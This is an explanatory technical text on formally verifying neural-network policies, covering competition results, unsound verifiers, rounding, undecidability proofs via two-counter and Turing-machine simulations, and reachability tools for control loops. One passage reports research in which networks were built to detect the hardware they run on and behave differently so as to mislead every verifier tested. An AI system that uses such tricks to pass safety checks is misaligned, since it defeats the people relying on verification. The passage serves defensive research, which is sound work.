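The main track of the 2026 contest had 3,373 queries about 467 networks. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of them (94%) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows some of its results.

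| Benchmark | Task of the networks | Parameters (weights and biases) | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | advising pilots | 13 thousand | 186 of 186 |
| NN4Sys | database and video-streaming decisions | 33 thousand to 37 million | 194 of 194 |
| VGGNet16 | classifying photographs | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet | classifying small pictures | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | classifying small pictures | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
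| ViT | classifying small pictures with a transformer | 68 to 76 thousand | 123 of 200 |

A network's size is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to check. The winner had less difficulty with the network of 138 million parameters than with transformers about two thousand times smaller. Difficulty also depends on the number of undecided neurons, the kind of layers, the size of the region X and the choice of queries. The ViT and CIFAR-100 sets were proposed with the easy queries already removed, so the shares in the table are not comparable across rows.

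The NN4Sys set is the closest to the congestion controller. Five of its neural networks choose the quality of a video stream as network conditions change, and the queries test, for instance, whether a larger input always leads to a larger output. The proposers had to simplify the original systems before the tools could handle them. One original design uses a network to choose which of several others to run, and the proposers replaced them all with a single larger network.

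How a network was trained also affects how easily it can be checked. For another set of 60,000 queries, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method intended to make proofs easier. α,β-CROWN still ran out of time on 2,994 of the queries, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. One of these classifiers labelled 83.5% of its test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, the tool proved that the label was right and stayed right under any change of up to 2/255 in each colour value. A wider version of the network labelled 85.4% correctly, but the proven share fell to 60.3% and timeouts rose from 6.6% to 14.3%. An owner may therefore have to choose between a slightly more accurate network and one about which more can be proved.

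### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers are programs and have bugs. The contest deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and awards 10 for a correct one. The organisers counted 94 results from the tool NeuralSAT as incorrect or missing a valid counterexample, 58 from nnenum, and one from the winner. An early prototype got the worst score, 955, which its developer attributed partly to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

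These counts include only the errors that somebody exposed. For most queries nobody knows the true answer in advance, so a "safe" verdict counts as correct unless another tool produces a counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 ViT queries and received full marks, while the winner proved 123. ACT may have been right, but the proposers had already removed the queries for which they could find counterexamples, so this set was unlikely to expose a mistake.

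SobolBox samples many inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports "safe" if it finds nothing bad. Its developer states that these verdicts are not sound. It still reported 115 ACAS Xu properties as proved and received no penalty on that benchmark. An unsound method can evidently score well when faults are easy to find, but this gives little reason to expect it to find a fault that somebody has hidden.

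Two of the benchmarks address this. The 3-SAT networks come with known answers, and SoundnessBench contains counterexamples planted where ordinary search tends to miss them. The winner's single penalty came from SoundnessBench. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 queries with no penalties, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding tool. In the longer term, the organisers want every "safe" verdict to come with a proof that a separate program can check, so that users no longer need to trust the verifier.

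### Finding every bad input

A single counterexample may be a rare exception or part of a large faulty region. Enumeration distinguishes the two cases by computing the whole set of inputs in X that lead to forbidden outputs. For a ReLU network, this set consists of pieces with flat sides, one or more for each on-off pattern that reaches Y. Computing the set exactly is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle, rather than finding one.

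Marzari and colleagues compare methods on policies for several control tasks. On VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance task, exact enumeration took 6,352 seconds. PREMAP, an approximate method, found 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds. Two methods based on random sampling covered about as much in under a second, with errors below 0.1%.

The other tasks were harder. PREMAP covered about 75% of the unsafe region for a policy that balances a pole on a cart and for one that lands a spacecraft. On Dubins rejoin, in which an aircraft joins another in formation, PREMAP took 656 seconds to cover 79%, while a sampling method covered 90% in 66 seconds. The comparison gives no exact results for these three tasks. According to the survey, exact methods tend to produce so many fragments that they run out of memory.

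Engineers can use a map that covers 90.8% of the unsafe region to repair an agent, either by collecting more training data in the marked area or by having the agent avoid it. They can't treat the rest of the input space as safe, because it includes the 9.2% of the unsafe region that the map misses. A guarantee requires an approximation that encloses every unsafe input, even though it will also include some safe ones. Such methods exist, but according to the survey they still scale poorly to large policies.

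The survey also used the plain query about X and Y to compare tools on how well policies withstand sensor noise. Many tools performed similarly on ACAS Xu, but on the other control tasks bound propagation began to outperform exact solvers as the number of queries grew. This matters for an agent that meets many different situations, because its owner has to run the same query on many regions.

### What to ask about a picture or a sentence

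The requirement was easy to write because the robot's inputs are distances. If it used a camera instead, the owner would have to define the set of all pictures that show an obstacle ahead. Bollig points out that anyone who could write down exactly when a picture shows a dog would probably not need a neural network to recognise one.

Researchers usually ask about *robustness* instead, meaning whether small changes to a particular picture leave the answer unchanged. This is easy to state because X is a box around the picture. But a proof of robustness does not show that the original answer was right, and it covers only pictures very close to the original. In one set of contest queries about indoor robots, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. The winner solved 99 of the 100 queries, but a real robot's camera moves much further between two frames.

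A second approach puts an image generator in front of the policy. One set of queries concerns a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The generator, also a neural network, draws the camera view given the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The generator and controller together form one network with four meaningful inputs, and nine tools answered all 60 queries about it. The answers apply only to images that the generator draws, so they do not cover a real runway with a puddle if the generator never learned to draw one.

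Sentences raise the same difficulty. The safeNLP benchmark uses small networks that screen messages to a chatbot, for example to detect when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Its developers took a sentence, generated variants with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn each variant into a list of 30 numbers. X is the smallest box that contains all the variants, and the query is whether the network classifies everything in the box correctly. The best tools answered all 1,080 queries, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for the other 662.

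Neither a counterexample nor a proof applies directly to sentences. A counterexample is a point in the box, and there may be no sentence that produces those 30 numbers. A proof covers the box, but a user's phrasing of the question may fall outside it. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers. These problems mostly disappear for a policy that reads a few measurements, such as the congestion controller, because its owner can state a range of delays and loss rates directly.

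### Rounding

Most verification methods treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision and round after every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, because 10¹⁶ + 1 is rounded to 10¹⁶. Reordering the sum as (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors and ordinary processors often add numbers in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs on each.

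In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) attacked neural network verifiers by building networks that detect features of the machine they run on, such as the order and precision of its arithmetic, and change their behavior accordingly. They could mislead every verifier they tested. They also proved that interval analysis and its variants do not necessarily bound the output of the deployed program, even when they correctly bound the output under exact arithmetic. A verifier that carefully accounts for its own rounding may therefore still be wrong about a network on a machine that adds numbers in a different order. They argue that closing this gap takes considerably more computation.

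The contest faced the same problem when judging counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample that violated the requirement only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the organisers have run each proposed counterexample with one fixed version of the software. If the output misses the forbidden region by no more than 0.0001, the tool that proposed the counterexample still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against a tool that reported a proof. The organisers acknowledge that borderline cases could still give different results on another machine.

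For an ordinary trained policy, the owner can avoid most rounding problems by asking for a proof that the score for driving forward stays at least 0.01 below the best alternative. Rounding differences in a small network are typically far smaller than this margin, so they would not change the robot's choice. The margin does not protect against weights designed to magnify rounding differences, so an owner who got the network from a stranger would need to verify it for the exact hardware and software that will run it.

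## Why does an endless loop make the question undecidable?

A policy that receives its own output as its next input can carry out any computation if its numbers can be arbitrarily large or precise. Deciding whether such a loop ever reaches an unsafe state is then as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. The question is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

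The result concerns networks in general. It does not put any particular agent beyond proof.

### Rice's theorem

The best-known limit on static analysis is Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 proof that every property of a program's behaviour is undecidable unless all programs have it or none do. This applies to properties such as "returns −1 for some input", but not to "contains an if-statement", which concerns the program's text.

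The proof builds on the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program eventually stops. Suppose somebody had written a function `halts` that always answered correctly. This program would refute it:

```
def contrary():
    if halts(contrary):
        while True:
            pass
```

If `halts` returns True, the program runs forever, and if it returns False, the program stops at once. Both answers are wrong, so no such function exists.

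Now suppose somebody had a tool that determines whether a program ever returns −1. To find out whether a program p stops, they could apply the tool to this one:

```
def q():
    p()
    return -1
```

Since q returns −1 exactly when p stops, the tool would solve the halting problem. A similar argument works for any other property of behaviour.

Rice's theorem only rules out an analyser that gives the right answer for every program. Engineers could still analyse the code of Mars probes because they accepted false alarms from their tool.

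The argument also does not apply to a single pass through a network. It requires the agent to contain an arbitrary program p, which may run forever, and a network with a fixed number of layers cannot contain one. For ReLU networks, Bollig proves that an algorithm can decide any statement built from weighted sums, comparisons, "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". One such statement is that two networks choose the same action for every input, which an owner might want to check before replacing a large network with a small one. No algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary programs give the same output for every input.

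The question remains decidable in principle when the loop runs for a fixed number of steps. If the environment also consists of weighted sums and ReLUs, ten steps of the loop amount to one much deeper network, and the algorithm that checks a single network still applies. The question becomes undecidable only when the number of steps has no limit.

### A machine with two counters

*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) studies whether any run from a given set of start states ever enters a given set of target states, for a given ReLU network and environment. If the target is the unsafe region, the answer "no" means that the agent is safe for unlimited time.

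Researchers already knew that this question is undecidable for sufficiently complicated environments, even without a controller. Schilling and Zimmermann wanted to know whether simple environments would make it tractable. They do not. The proof works with an environment that merely hands the network's output N(x) back as the next state:

x′ = N(x)

The proof turns a *two-counter machine* into a network. Such a machine has two counters, c₀ and c₁, which hold whole numbers from 0 upwards, and a numbered list of instructions. There are three kinds:

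- INC(i) adds 1 to counter i and moves to the next line.
- DEC(i) subtracts 1 from counter i, unless it is already 0, and moves to the next line.
- JZ(i, ℓ) jumps to line ℓ if counter i is 0, and otherwise moves to the next line.

The last line is STOP. The machine starts on line 0 with both counters at 0. The current line number p and the two counter values fully describe the machine at any moment.

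A counter can hold an arbitrarily large number, and a large number can encode several small ones. For example, one counter can store the values a and b as 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ. Adding 1 to a then means doubling the counter, which the machine does by repeatedly taking 1 from it and adding 2 to the other counter. With encodings like this, two-counter machines can carry out any computation, so whether a given machine ever reaches STOP is undecidable. Schilling and Zimmermann cite Marvin Minsky's 1967 textbook on computation for this result.

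Here is a machine with three lines:

```
0: INC(0)
1: JZ(1, 0)
2: STOP
```

Line 0 raises c₀ to 1. Line 1 checks c₁ and jumps back to line 0 because c₁ is 0. No instruction changes c₁, so the machine loops forever and c₀ keeps increasing. If line 1 were JZ(0, 0) instead, the machine would check c₀, which is 1, and continue to STOP.

### One instruction in numbers

The network has three inputs, p, c₀ and c₁, and its three outputs are their values one instruction later. It contains a small group of neurons, a *gadget*, for every line except STOP. All gadgets compute at every step, but only the one for the current line changes the values. The others copy their inputs.

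Each gadget therefore needs a signal a that is 1 when p equals its line number ℓ and 0 otherwise. Various weights achieve this for whole numbers. One choice is

a = ReLU(p − ℓ + 1) − 2 ReLU(p − ℓ) + ReLU(p − ℓ − 1)

For p = ℓ the three terms are 1, 0 and 0, so a = 1. For p = ℓ + 1 they are 2, −2 and 0, so a = 0. For larger p the terms also cancel, and for p < ℓ they are all zero.

With this signal the instructions are short formulas. INC(0) adds a to both p and c₀. DEC(0) adds a to p and replaces c₀ with ReLU(c₀ − a), where the ReLU keeps the counter from falling below 0. A jump needs a second signal,

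b = ReLU(a − cᵢ)

which is 1 only if this line is the current one and counter i is 0. The new line number is then p + a + (ℓ′ − ℓ − 1)b, where ℓ′ is the line to jump to.

Suppose the three-line machine is on line 0 with c₀ = 5 and c₁ = 0, so that the state is (0, 5, 0).

The gadget for line 0 has a = 1 and outputs (1, 6, 0). The gadget for line 1 has a = 0 and outputs a copy, (0, 5, 0). The output layer adds the two, which gives (1, 11, 0), and subtracts the surplus copy of the input. The result is (1, 6, 0), as the instruction requires. (A machine with k lines has k − 1 gadgets, so the output layer subtracts the input k − 2 times.)

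At the next step, the gadget for line 1 is active. Both a and b are 1, so the new line number is 1 + 1 + (0 − 1 − 1) = 0. The machine jumps back to line 0, and the state becomes (0, 6, 0).

On the STOP line, every signal is 0, all gadgets copy, and the state does not change. So if the owner declares every state with p = 2 unsafe, the loop reaches an unsafe state exactly when the machine stops.

A program can translate any two-counter machine into such a loop in the same way. An algorithm that could decide safety for every loop of this kind would therefore also solve the halting problem for these machines. It would even settle famous questions in mathematics, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A two-counter machine can search for a counterexample and stop if it finds one, and the corresponding network is safe exactly if the conjecture is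 true.

Schilling and Zimmermann's networks are simple, with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights. There is a single start state, and the target only requires one output to equal a given number.

A single wide hidden layer is also enough if the network can have more inputs and outputs. The six original hidden layers are placed side by side within it, and each step of the loop carries the intermediate results from one to the next. Seven steps of the new loop compute one step of the old loop. A 1 moves around a separate ring of seven numbers so that only every seventh output counts.

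The argument does not depend on neural networks being opaque. Schilling and Zimmermann mention an earlier construction that encodes the same machines in decision trees, which only compare one variable at a time with a constant. A hand-written controller could also contain the machine's instructions. Replacing the network with a readable policy would make many agents easier to analyse, but the general question would still be undecidable.

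### Finding danger and confirming safety

It is easier to establish that a loop is unsafe than that it is safe. With one start state, somebody can run the loop and check each state as it appears. This check finds an unsafe state after finitely many steps if the loop ever reaches one, but never ends if the loop is safe. The question "Is this loop unsafe?" is therefore *semi-decidable*, meaning that a procedure can always confirm a "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no".

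If an agent has infinitely many start states, it can't be checked by running it from each one. A ReLU network maps a region with flat sides to finitely many regions with flat sides. If the environment does too, a program can instead calculate every state the loop can be in after one step, two steps and so on, and check each time whether any of them is unsafe.

Schilling and Zimmermann prove a more general version, in which finite automata read the digits of real numbers. Their version covers environments that switch between several linear rules, which can be used to model adaptive cruise control. For all of these environments, an algorithm finds an unsafe run whenever one exists.

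No sound verifier can eventually confirm every safe loop. If one could, running it alongside a search for unsafe runs would decide whether any given loop is safe, because one of the two would always finish. The question is undecidable, so for every sound verifier there is a safe loop that it never confirms. In static analysis terms, no tool for unlimited horizons is both sound and complete.

No computer program can calculate, from the size of a network, how many steps the loop must stay out of the target to prove that it will never enter. If one could, an owner could run the loop for that many steps and have the answer, and the question would be decidable. Some small networks stay out of the target for an enormous number of steps and then enter it.

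### What a limit on the number of steps changes

Most owners could accept a limit on the number of steps, such as the 77,760,000 that the congestion controller takes in its ninety days of service. The question is then decidable for loops like these, but the computation needed to answer it depends heavily on the limit.

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) worked out how in *Iterated Narrow Networks*. The state consists of four numbers between 0 and 1, and each layer of the network has at most four neurons, though there may be many layers. They ask whether some start state in a given region reaches a target region within T steps.

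Complexity theory measures the resources needed to answer a question relative to the question's length in symbols, so the notation for T matters. *Unary* notation uses one stroke for each step, whereas *binary* notation uses zeros and ones and needs only one more digit when T doubles.

| Notation for the limit | Symbols for 77,760,000 steps | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Unary | 77,760,000 | NP-complete |
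| Binary | 27 | NEXP-complete |
| No limit | none | undecidable |

When the step limit is written in unary, the question is in the same complexity class as checking a single decision, and for the same reason. The list of on-off states that proves a "yes" answer now needs one bit per ReLU per step. The list therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps, but so does the question, because a unary limit has one stroke for every step.

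When the limit is written in binary, the same list can be exponentially longer than the question. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer in exponential time. The hardest of these, the NEXP-complete problems, provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

Writing the agent's repeated passes as a loop does not change the work of verifying a given number of them. A network with ten layers of four ReLUs has 40 ReLUs, so one pass has at most 2⁴⁰ on-off patterns, about a trillion. At ten passes a second, ninety days of operation involve 3.1 billion on-off states, which gives up to 2 to the power of 3.1 billion patterns. A verifier will normally avoid checking almost all of them, but nobody knows how to do this in the worst case.

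### A computer's memory in one number

To show that these questions are as hard as the table states, Bournez and colleagues build a network that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a finite set of internal states and a tape of unlimited length, on which it reads and writes one symbol at a time. The network simulates each step of the machine in a fixed number of passes.

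The tape has to be encoded as numbers between 0 and 1. Ordinary binary fractions don't work because 0.0111… and 0.1000… are the same number, so two different tapes would have the same encoding. A ReLU network also couldn't extract the first digit, because it computes a continuous function, which cannot jump from 0 to 1 at the point where that digit changes.

The solution, which goes back to work by Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag in 1991, is to write the tape in base 4 and use only the digits 1 and 3. The tape "1, 0" becomes the digits 3 and 1, which stand for 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. Numbers that begin with the digit 1 now lie between 0.25 and 0.5, and numbers that begin with 3 lie between 0.75 and 1. The gap between the two groups gives a continuous function room to climb:

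first digit = 1 + 8 ReLU(x − 0.5) − 8 ReLU(x − 0.75)

For x = 0.8125 this is 1 + 2.5 − 0.5 = 3. To move to the next symbol, the network subtracts the first digit from 4x. Here that gives 3.25 − 3 = 0.25, which encodes the one remaining digit, 1.

In a verification query the start region is a solid box, and almost no point in it encodes a valid tape. A point such as 0.125, which has the base-4 digits 0 and 2, might reach the target for reasons unrelated to the machine. Bournez and colleagues prevent this by using the fourth number as an alarm. It starts at 0, rises as soon as the simulation reads a digit other than 1 or 3, and never falls. For 0.125 it jumps to 0.5 at the first step. The target requires the alarm to be 0, so points that raise the alarm can never reach the target.

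The paper concludes that certification gets harder with depth or the number of steps, and not with width. The theorem supports part of this, since it shows that keeping a network narrow does not make verification easy. But width can also make verification harder, since even a single decision by a network with one wide hidden layer can be hard to check.

The question remains undecidable even if the owner accepts an approximate answer. With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can always compute the loop's worst output to within a fixed error below 1/4.

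### All networks or one network

Undecidability means that no single algorithm can answer every question in an infinite family. Each question can still have an answer, and that answer may be easy to prove. For example, the halving controller is a ReLU loop, and one line was enough to prove it safe for unlimited time.

Proofs about particular long-running agents may still be possible even though the general problem is undecidable. It is also undecidable for hand-written programs with loops, and engineers routinely obtain proofs about those. The undecidability theorem does justify scepticism towards a tool that is supposed to settle every case.

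It is less clear how close trained policies come to the hard cases. Schilling and Zimmermann's networks, like those of Bournez and colleagues, have weights worked out by hand, without training, to simulate a computer. Simulating a tape also depends on stretching distances, because every move to the next symbol multiplies a number by 4, so ever finer digits of the start state affect the computation. The halving controller instead makes small differences smaller. Bournez and colleagues believe that networks that never stretch distances avoid the two harder levels of the table, but they list this as an open problem.

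Stretching alone does not make a loop hard to analyse. If a controller's state grows by 0.1% at every step, distances stretch too, but the state will clearly cross its limit eventually.

### Numbers that fit in a computer

The two-counter machine needs counters of unlimited size and the simulated tape needs unlimited precision, and no physical computer has either. According to *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024), proofs that neural networks can simulate every Turing machine require unbounded precision, whereas implementations commonly use floating-point numbers of fixed size.

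Both simulations break down with ordinary floating-point numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number can count by ones only up to 16,777,216, because adding 1 to that is rounded away. A network that counts in such numbers stops behaving like the machine at that point or earlier. The tape simulation is more limited. An error of size ε grows to about 4ᵏε after k moves, so each additional symbol needs two more bits of precision. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, enough for about 26 symbols.

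A loop with fixed-size numbers also has only finitely many states. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) gives a limit of 2^(kD) states for recurrent networks, which pass their own state from step to step as D values of k bits each. Three 32-bit values allow at most 2⁹⁶ states, or about 8 × 10²⁸.

With at most 2⁹⁶ possible states, the question is decidable. If the next state depends only on the current one, the loop must return to an earlier state within 2⁹⁶ steps and repeat itself from there. Running it for 2⁹⁶ steps without reaching an unsafe state therefore proves that it will never reach one.

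Simulating the loop would take little memory but an impractical amount of time. According to *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026), a computer can simulate a recurrent network with s bits of precision in roughly s bits of memory. For the three-value loop, the owner would need to store only the current state and a count of the steps. But at a billion steps a second, the run would take about 2.5 trillion years.

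Enumeration works for very small loops. A controller whose only state is one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion states, and a laptop could check them all in minutes. A controller with ten such numbers has 2³²⁰ states, and the observations of a congestion controller can easily be that large. The question is still decidable in principle for an agent of that size, but this doesn't help in practice because there are too many states to check.

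Checking a single decision remains NP-complete even when the network computes with fixed-width numbers, as *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) proves. Rounding replaces a continuous range with separate points, and problems about separate points are often harder, as with the switches that must be exactly 0 or 1.

The count of 2⁹⁶ also holds only if the three values are the whole state of the loop. For a congestion controller, the state includes the queues in every router on the path and the behaviour of every other sender. An owner can describe these with a finite model, but each state may then have many possible successors, so the search has to cover every state that some sequence of responses could produce, rather than follow a single run.

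## How do tools follow an agent for a limited number of steps?

Tools follow an agent by calculating, for each step up to the horizon, a set that contains every state the closed loop could be in. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the agent is safe for that many steps. But the calculated sets often grow much faster than the true ones, and current tools usually manage a few dozen steps. Another method chains copies of the network, one for each step, and gives the chain to a verifier. This avoids the growth, but the chain soon becomes too hard to check.

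### One step at a time

The *reachable set* contains all the states that the loop can be in after a given number of steps. Calculating it exactly is usually too expensive, so *reachability analysis* works with over-approximations. The tool starts from a simple set, such as a box, that contains every start state. It then repeats four operations:

1. Bound the network's output over the current set, using the bound propagation that also checks single decisions.
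2. Put the current set and these bounds through the model of the environment.
3. Enclose the result in a new set with a simple shape.
4. Check whether the new set overlaps the unsafe region.

An overlap may be a false alarm, so the tool can then simulate runs from individual start states to look for a real violation.

Physical environments add a complication. A drone keeps moving while its controller waits to make the next decision, so the model consists of differential equations, and the tool must also enclose the states between decisions. Many tools do this with *Taylor models*, which consist of a polynomial and an interval that covers the polynomial's error. A cruder option is Euler's method, which treats the rate of change f as constant over a short time Δt:

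x(k + 1) = x(k) + f(x(k)) Δt

### Why the sets grow

The sets of states that a tool computes grow even for the one-variable controller, which needs no differential equations. The state x starts in [−1, 1], so the correction u lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. The environment subtracts u from x. A tool that treats u as independent of x must include the case where x = 1 and u = −0.5, although the network never produces that correction in that state. The tool therefore computes a range of [−1.5, 1.5] for the next state. At the second step, it computes a range of [−0.75, 0.75] for the correction and [−2.25, 2.25] for the state. This exceeds the limit of 2, so the tool raises a false alarm.

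| Steps | True reachable set | Set from intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| 1 | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−1.5, 1.5] |
| 2 | [−0.25, 0.25] | [−2.25, 2.25] |
| 10 | [−0.001, 0.001] | [−57.7, 57.7] |

After ten steps, the calculated set is 59,049 times too wide. The error comes from the subtraction. The bounds on u are already exact for each set, so a better verifier for the network would not help.

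Swapping the two output weights produces the faulty controller whose state grows by half at every step. Its corrections also lie in [−0.5, 0.5] at first, so the tool calculates the same sets for it, and for this controller they are correct.

### Keeping the sets tight

The most direct remedy is to keep the dependence between u and x. For t between −1 and 1, ReLU(t) is never below t and never above (t + 1)/2. Applying the first line to ReLU(x) and the second to ReLU(−x) gives

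u ≥ 0.5x − 0.5(1 − x)/2 = 0.75x − 0.25

and therefore

x′ = x − u ≤ 0.25x + 0.25 ≤ 0.5

The same argument gives −0.5 as the lower limit, so the calculated set equals the true set. With rescaled lines, the calculated set also halves at every later step.

This takes more computation because the tool has to track formulas instead of pairs of numbers. To relate the tenth state to the first, it has to pass a formula through ten copies of the network and the environment, and each copy can loosen the bounds. Most environments also contain products or sines, which need separate bounds.

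Splitting the start set into pieces works even with plain intervals. At each step, the midpoint of a piece halves while its width grows by half, so the pieces must start narrow enough not to reach the limit before the horizon. For ten steps, 29 equal pieces are enough, but twenty steps require 1,663. A computer can process the pieces in parallel, but their number multiplies with every state variable. If each of four variables needed 29 pieces, there would be 707,281 boxes.

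A third remedy is to use shapes other than boxes. Suppose an environment turns a square of states by 45 degrees at each step. The smallest upright box around the turned square is about 1.41 times as wide as the square. After eight steps the square is back in its original position, but a tool that draws a new box at every step ends up with one 16 times as wide as the square. A *zonotope* is the shape a box takes when a linear formula stretches, turns or flattens it, so it can turn with the states. However, its description tends to get longer with every step, and simplifying the description makes the shape looser.

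### Twelve problems and four tools

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of an annual friendly competition for tools that analyse neural networks in closed loops. The four tools in 2026 were CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. The table leaves out immrax, which assumes that the network reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals, and shows the best results of the other three. Some of the controller sizes come from *Closing the Loop* by Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), who tested their own method on many of the same problems.

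| Problem | State variables | Hidden layers of the controller | Steps | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 of 20 neurons | 50 | proved in 0.5 s |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 3 of 100 or 3 of 20 | 20 or 10 | three controllers proved in 0.1 to 2.9 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 of 500 | 50 | proved in 7 s |
| Aircraft avoiding a collision | 3, plus the last advice | 9 networks with 5 of 20 | 10 | depends on the initial climb rate |
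| Single pendulum | 2 | 2 of 25 | 20 | proved in 0.6 s |
| Double pendulum | 4 | at most 1,000 neurons in all | 20 | one controller proved in 67 s, one refuted |
| Airplane | 12 | 100, 100 and 20 | 20 | refuted in 2 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 of 64 | 30 | proved in 3 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 of 64 | 50 | proved in 33 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | 40 | unsolved |
| Robot navigation | 4 | 2 of 64 | 30 | two controllers proved in 2 s and 135 s |
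| Pole on a cart | 4 | at most 1,000 neurons in all | 500 | proved only for a smaller start set |

These networks are far smaller than those that verifiers handle in a single pass, some of which have millions of weights. The horizons are short too. At ten decisions a second, 500 steps would cover the first 50 seconds of the congestion controller's ninety days.

The choice of remedy made a large difference on the quadrotor. CORA, which uses a curved kind of zonotope, took 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the start set into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only with a start set 100 times narrower in each of six variables.

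For the docking spacecraft, simulated runs look stable, but the sets CORA computes grow rapidly over time. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety rule, the only nonlinear one in the competition. Balancing the pole on a cart is difficult because the controller acts 50 times a second, so errors can accumulate over many steps. CORA proved the requirement for the pole after shrinking each side of the box of starting states to 40% of its length, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume.

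Training can greatly affect how long CORA takes to analyze a controller. The developers trained one of the two navigation controllers with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other by updating its weights using whole sets of possible states instead of single points. CORA needed 412 seconds for the first and 2.3 seconds for the second, although the two networks are the same size.

Some of the proofs cover less than the original requirement. The collision-avoidance system must be safe whichever permitted acceleration the pilot chooses, but each analysis assumed a fixed rule for choosing it. If the pilot always picks the middle value, the system is safe for two of the four initial climb rates. If the pilot always picks the value that brings the aircraft closer together, it is safe for only one.

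The result can also depend on how the model treats time. Three tools proved that the single pendulum stays within its allowed range when the network acts every 0.05 seconds. immrax found that the same controller fails when it reacts continuously. Akinwande and colleagues also found a violation when they replaced the differential equations with Euler steps.

### Splitting in the middle of a run

Akinwande and colleagues developed CLIPPER, which applies branch-and-bound to the whole loop. CLIPPER unrolls the loop into one graph that contains a copy of the network and of the environment model for every step. It encloses each nonlinear function in the environment between two flat surfaces, much as verifiers enclose a ReLU between two lines. This lets it carry linear bounds through the network and the environment together, from a late step back to the start.

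By default, CLIPPER calculates a new box at each step, which is fast but discards the dependence between steps. If a box fails the safety check, CLIPPER recalculates the bounds for that step with the dependence included. If the bounds are still too loose, it can split the start set, a neuron, or the state at an intermediate step. For example, it can analyze runs in which a vehicle is slow at step 15 separately from those in which it is fast. It chooses the split it estimates will tighten the bounds most.

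In an experiment with two of the problems and 96 pieces each, splitting intermediate states as well as the start set made the final set's volume 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller but took 15% to 25% more time.

The main test used 12 instances from the 2025 competition, converted to Euler steps. The requirement holds in eight of them. CLIPPER proved six of these and CORA five. CLIPPER took 0.7 seconds on one problem for which OvertPoly, an earlier tool based on exact optimisation, needed 562 seconds. CORA was faster on the unicycle and on both navigation controllers, probably because it uses zonotopes, which can rotate, unlike CLIPPER's boxes. No tool solved the quadrotor or the docking spacecraft in this form.

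The comparison somewhat favours CLIPPER, which is designed for discrete steps. The team had to modify CROWN-Reach's source code to make it work with discrete steps. The modified version failed on cruise control, a problem CROWN-Reach solved in three seconds in the 2026 competition.

CLIPPER never split a neuron in these tests, because most of the looseness came from the environment models. Only seven of the 500 neurons in the unicycle's controller were undecided in the first pass. For controllers of this size, the main obstacle seems to be the environment rather than the network.

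A car that uses a camera to brake was a harder test. An earlier study by Cai, Fan and Bak divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells but could not settle 3,868 of them. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these and left 2,752 open. Of the settled cells, 1,105 needed only a simple physical argument that drag would stop the car in time even if the network never braked. The other 11 required an analysis of the network.

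### A chain of copies

A verifier that can check one pass through a network can also check several passes if someone joins them together. For two steps of the one-variable controller, the verifier receives two copies of the network. The first has the input x₀ and the output u₀, and the second has the input x₁ and the output u₁. Linear conditions connect them:

x₁ = x₀ − u₀, x₂ = x₁ − u₁

The query is whether any x₀ in [−1, 1] makes x₁ or x₂ exceed 2 in absolute value. An exact verifier accounts for all the dependence between the steps, so it raises no false alarms.

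However, the query gets harder with each copy. Ten copies of this controller contain 20 ReLUs, which have about a million on-off patterns. Only two of those patterns matter in this loop, because the state never changes sign. Verifiers can't rely on so few patterns mattering in larger networks.

Software engineers call this search for violations up to k steps long *bounded model checking*. *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (Kazak, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) applied it to deep reinforcement learning with a tool called Verily. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) introduced whiRL, which handles longer sequences of steps. Both papers studied agents built for computer systems. Pensieve chooses the quality of a video stream, DeepRM assigns jobs to a cluster of computers, and Custard and Aurora control network congestion.

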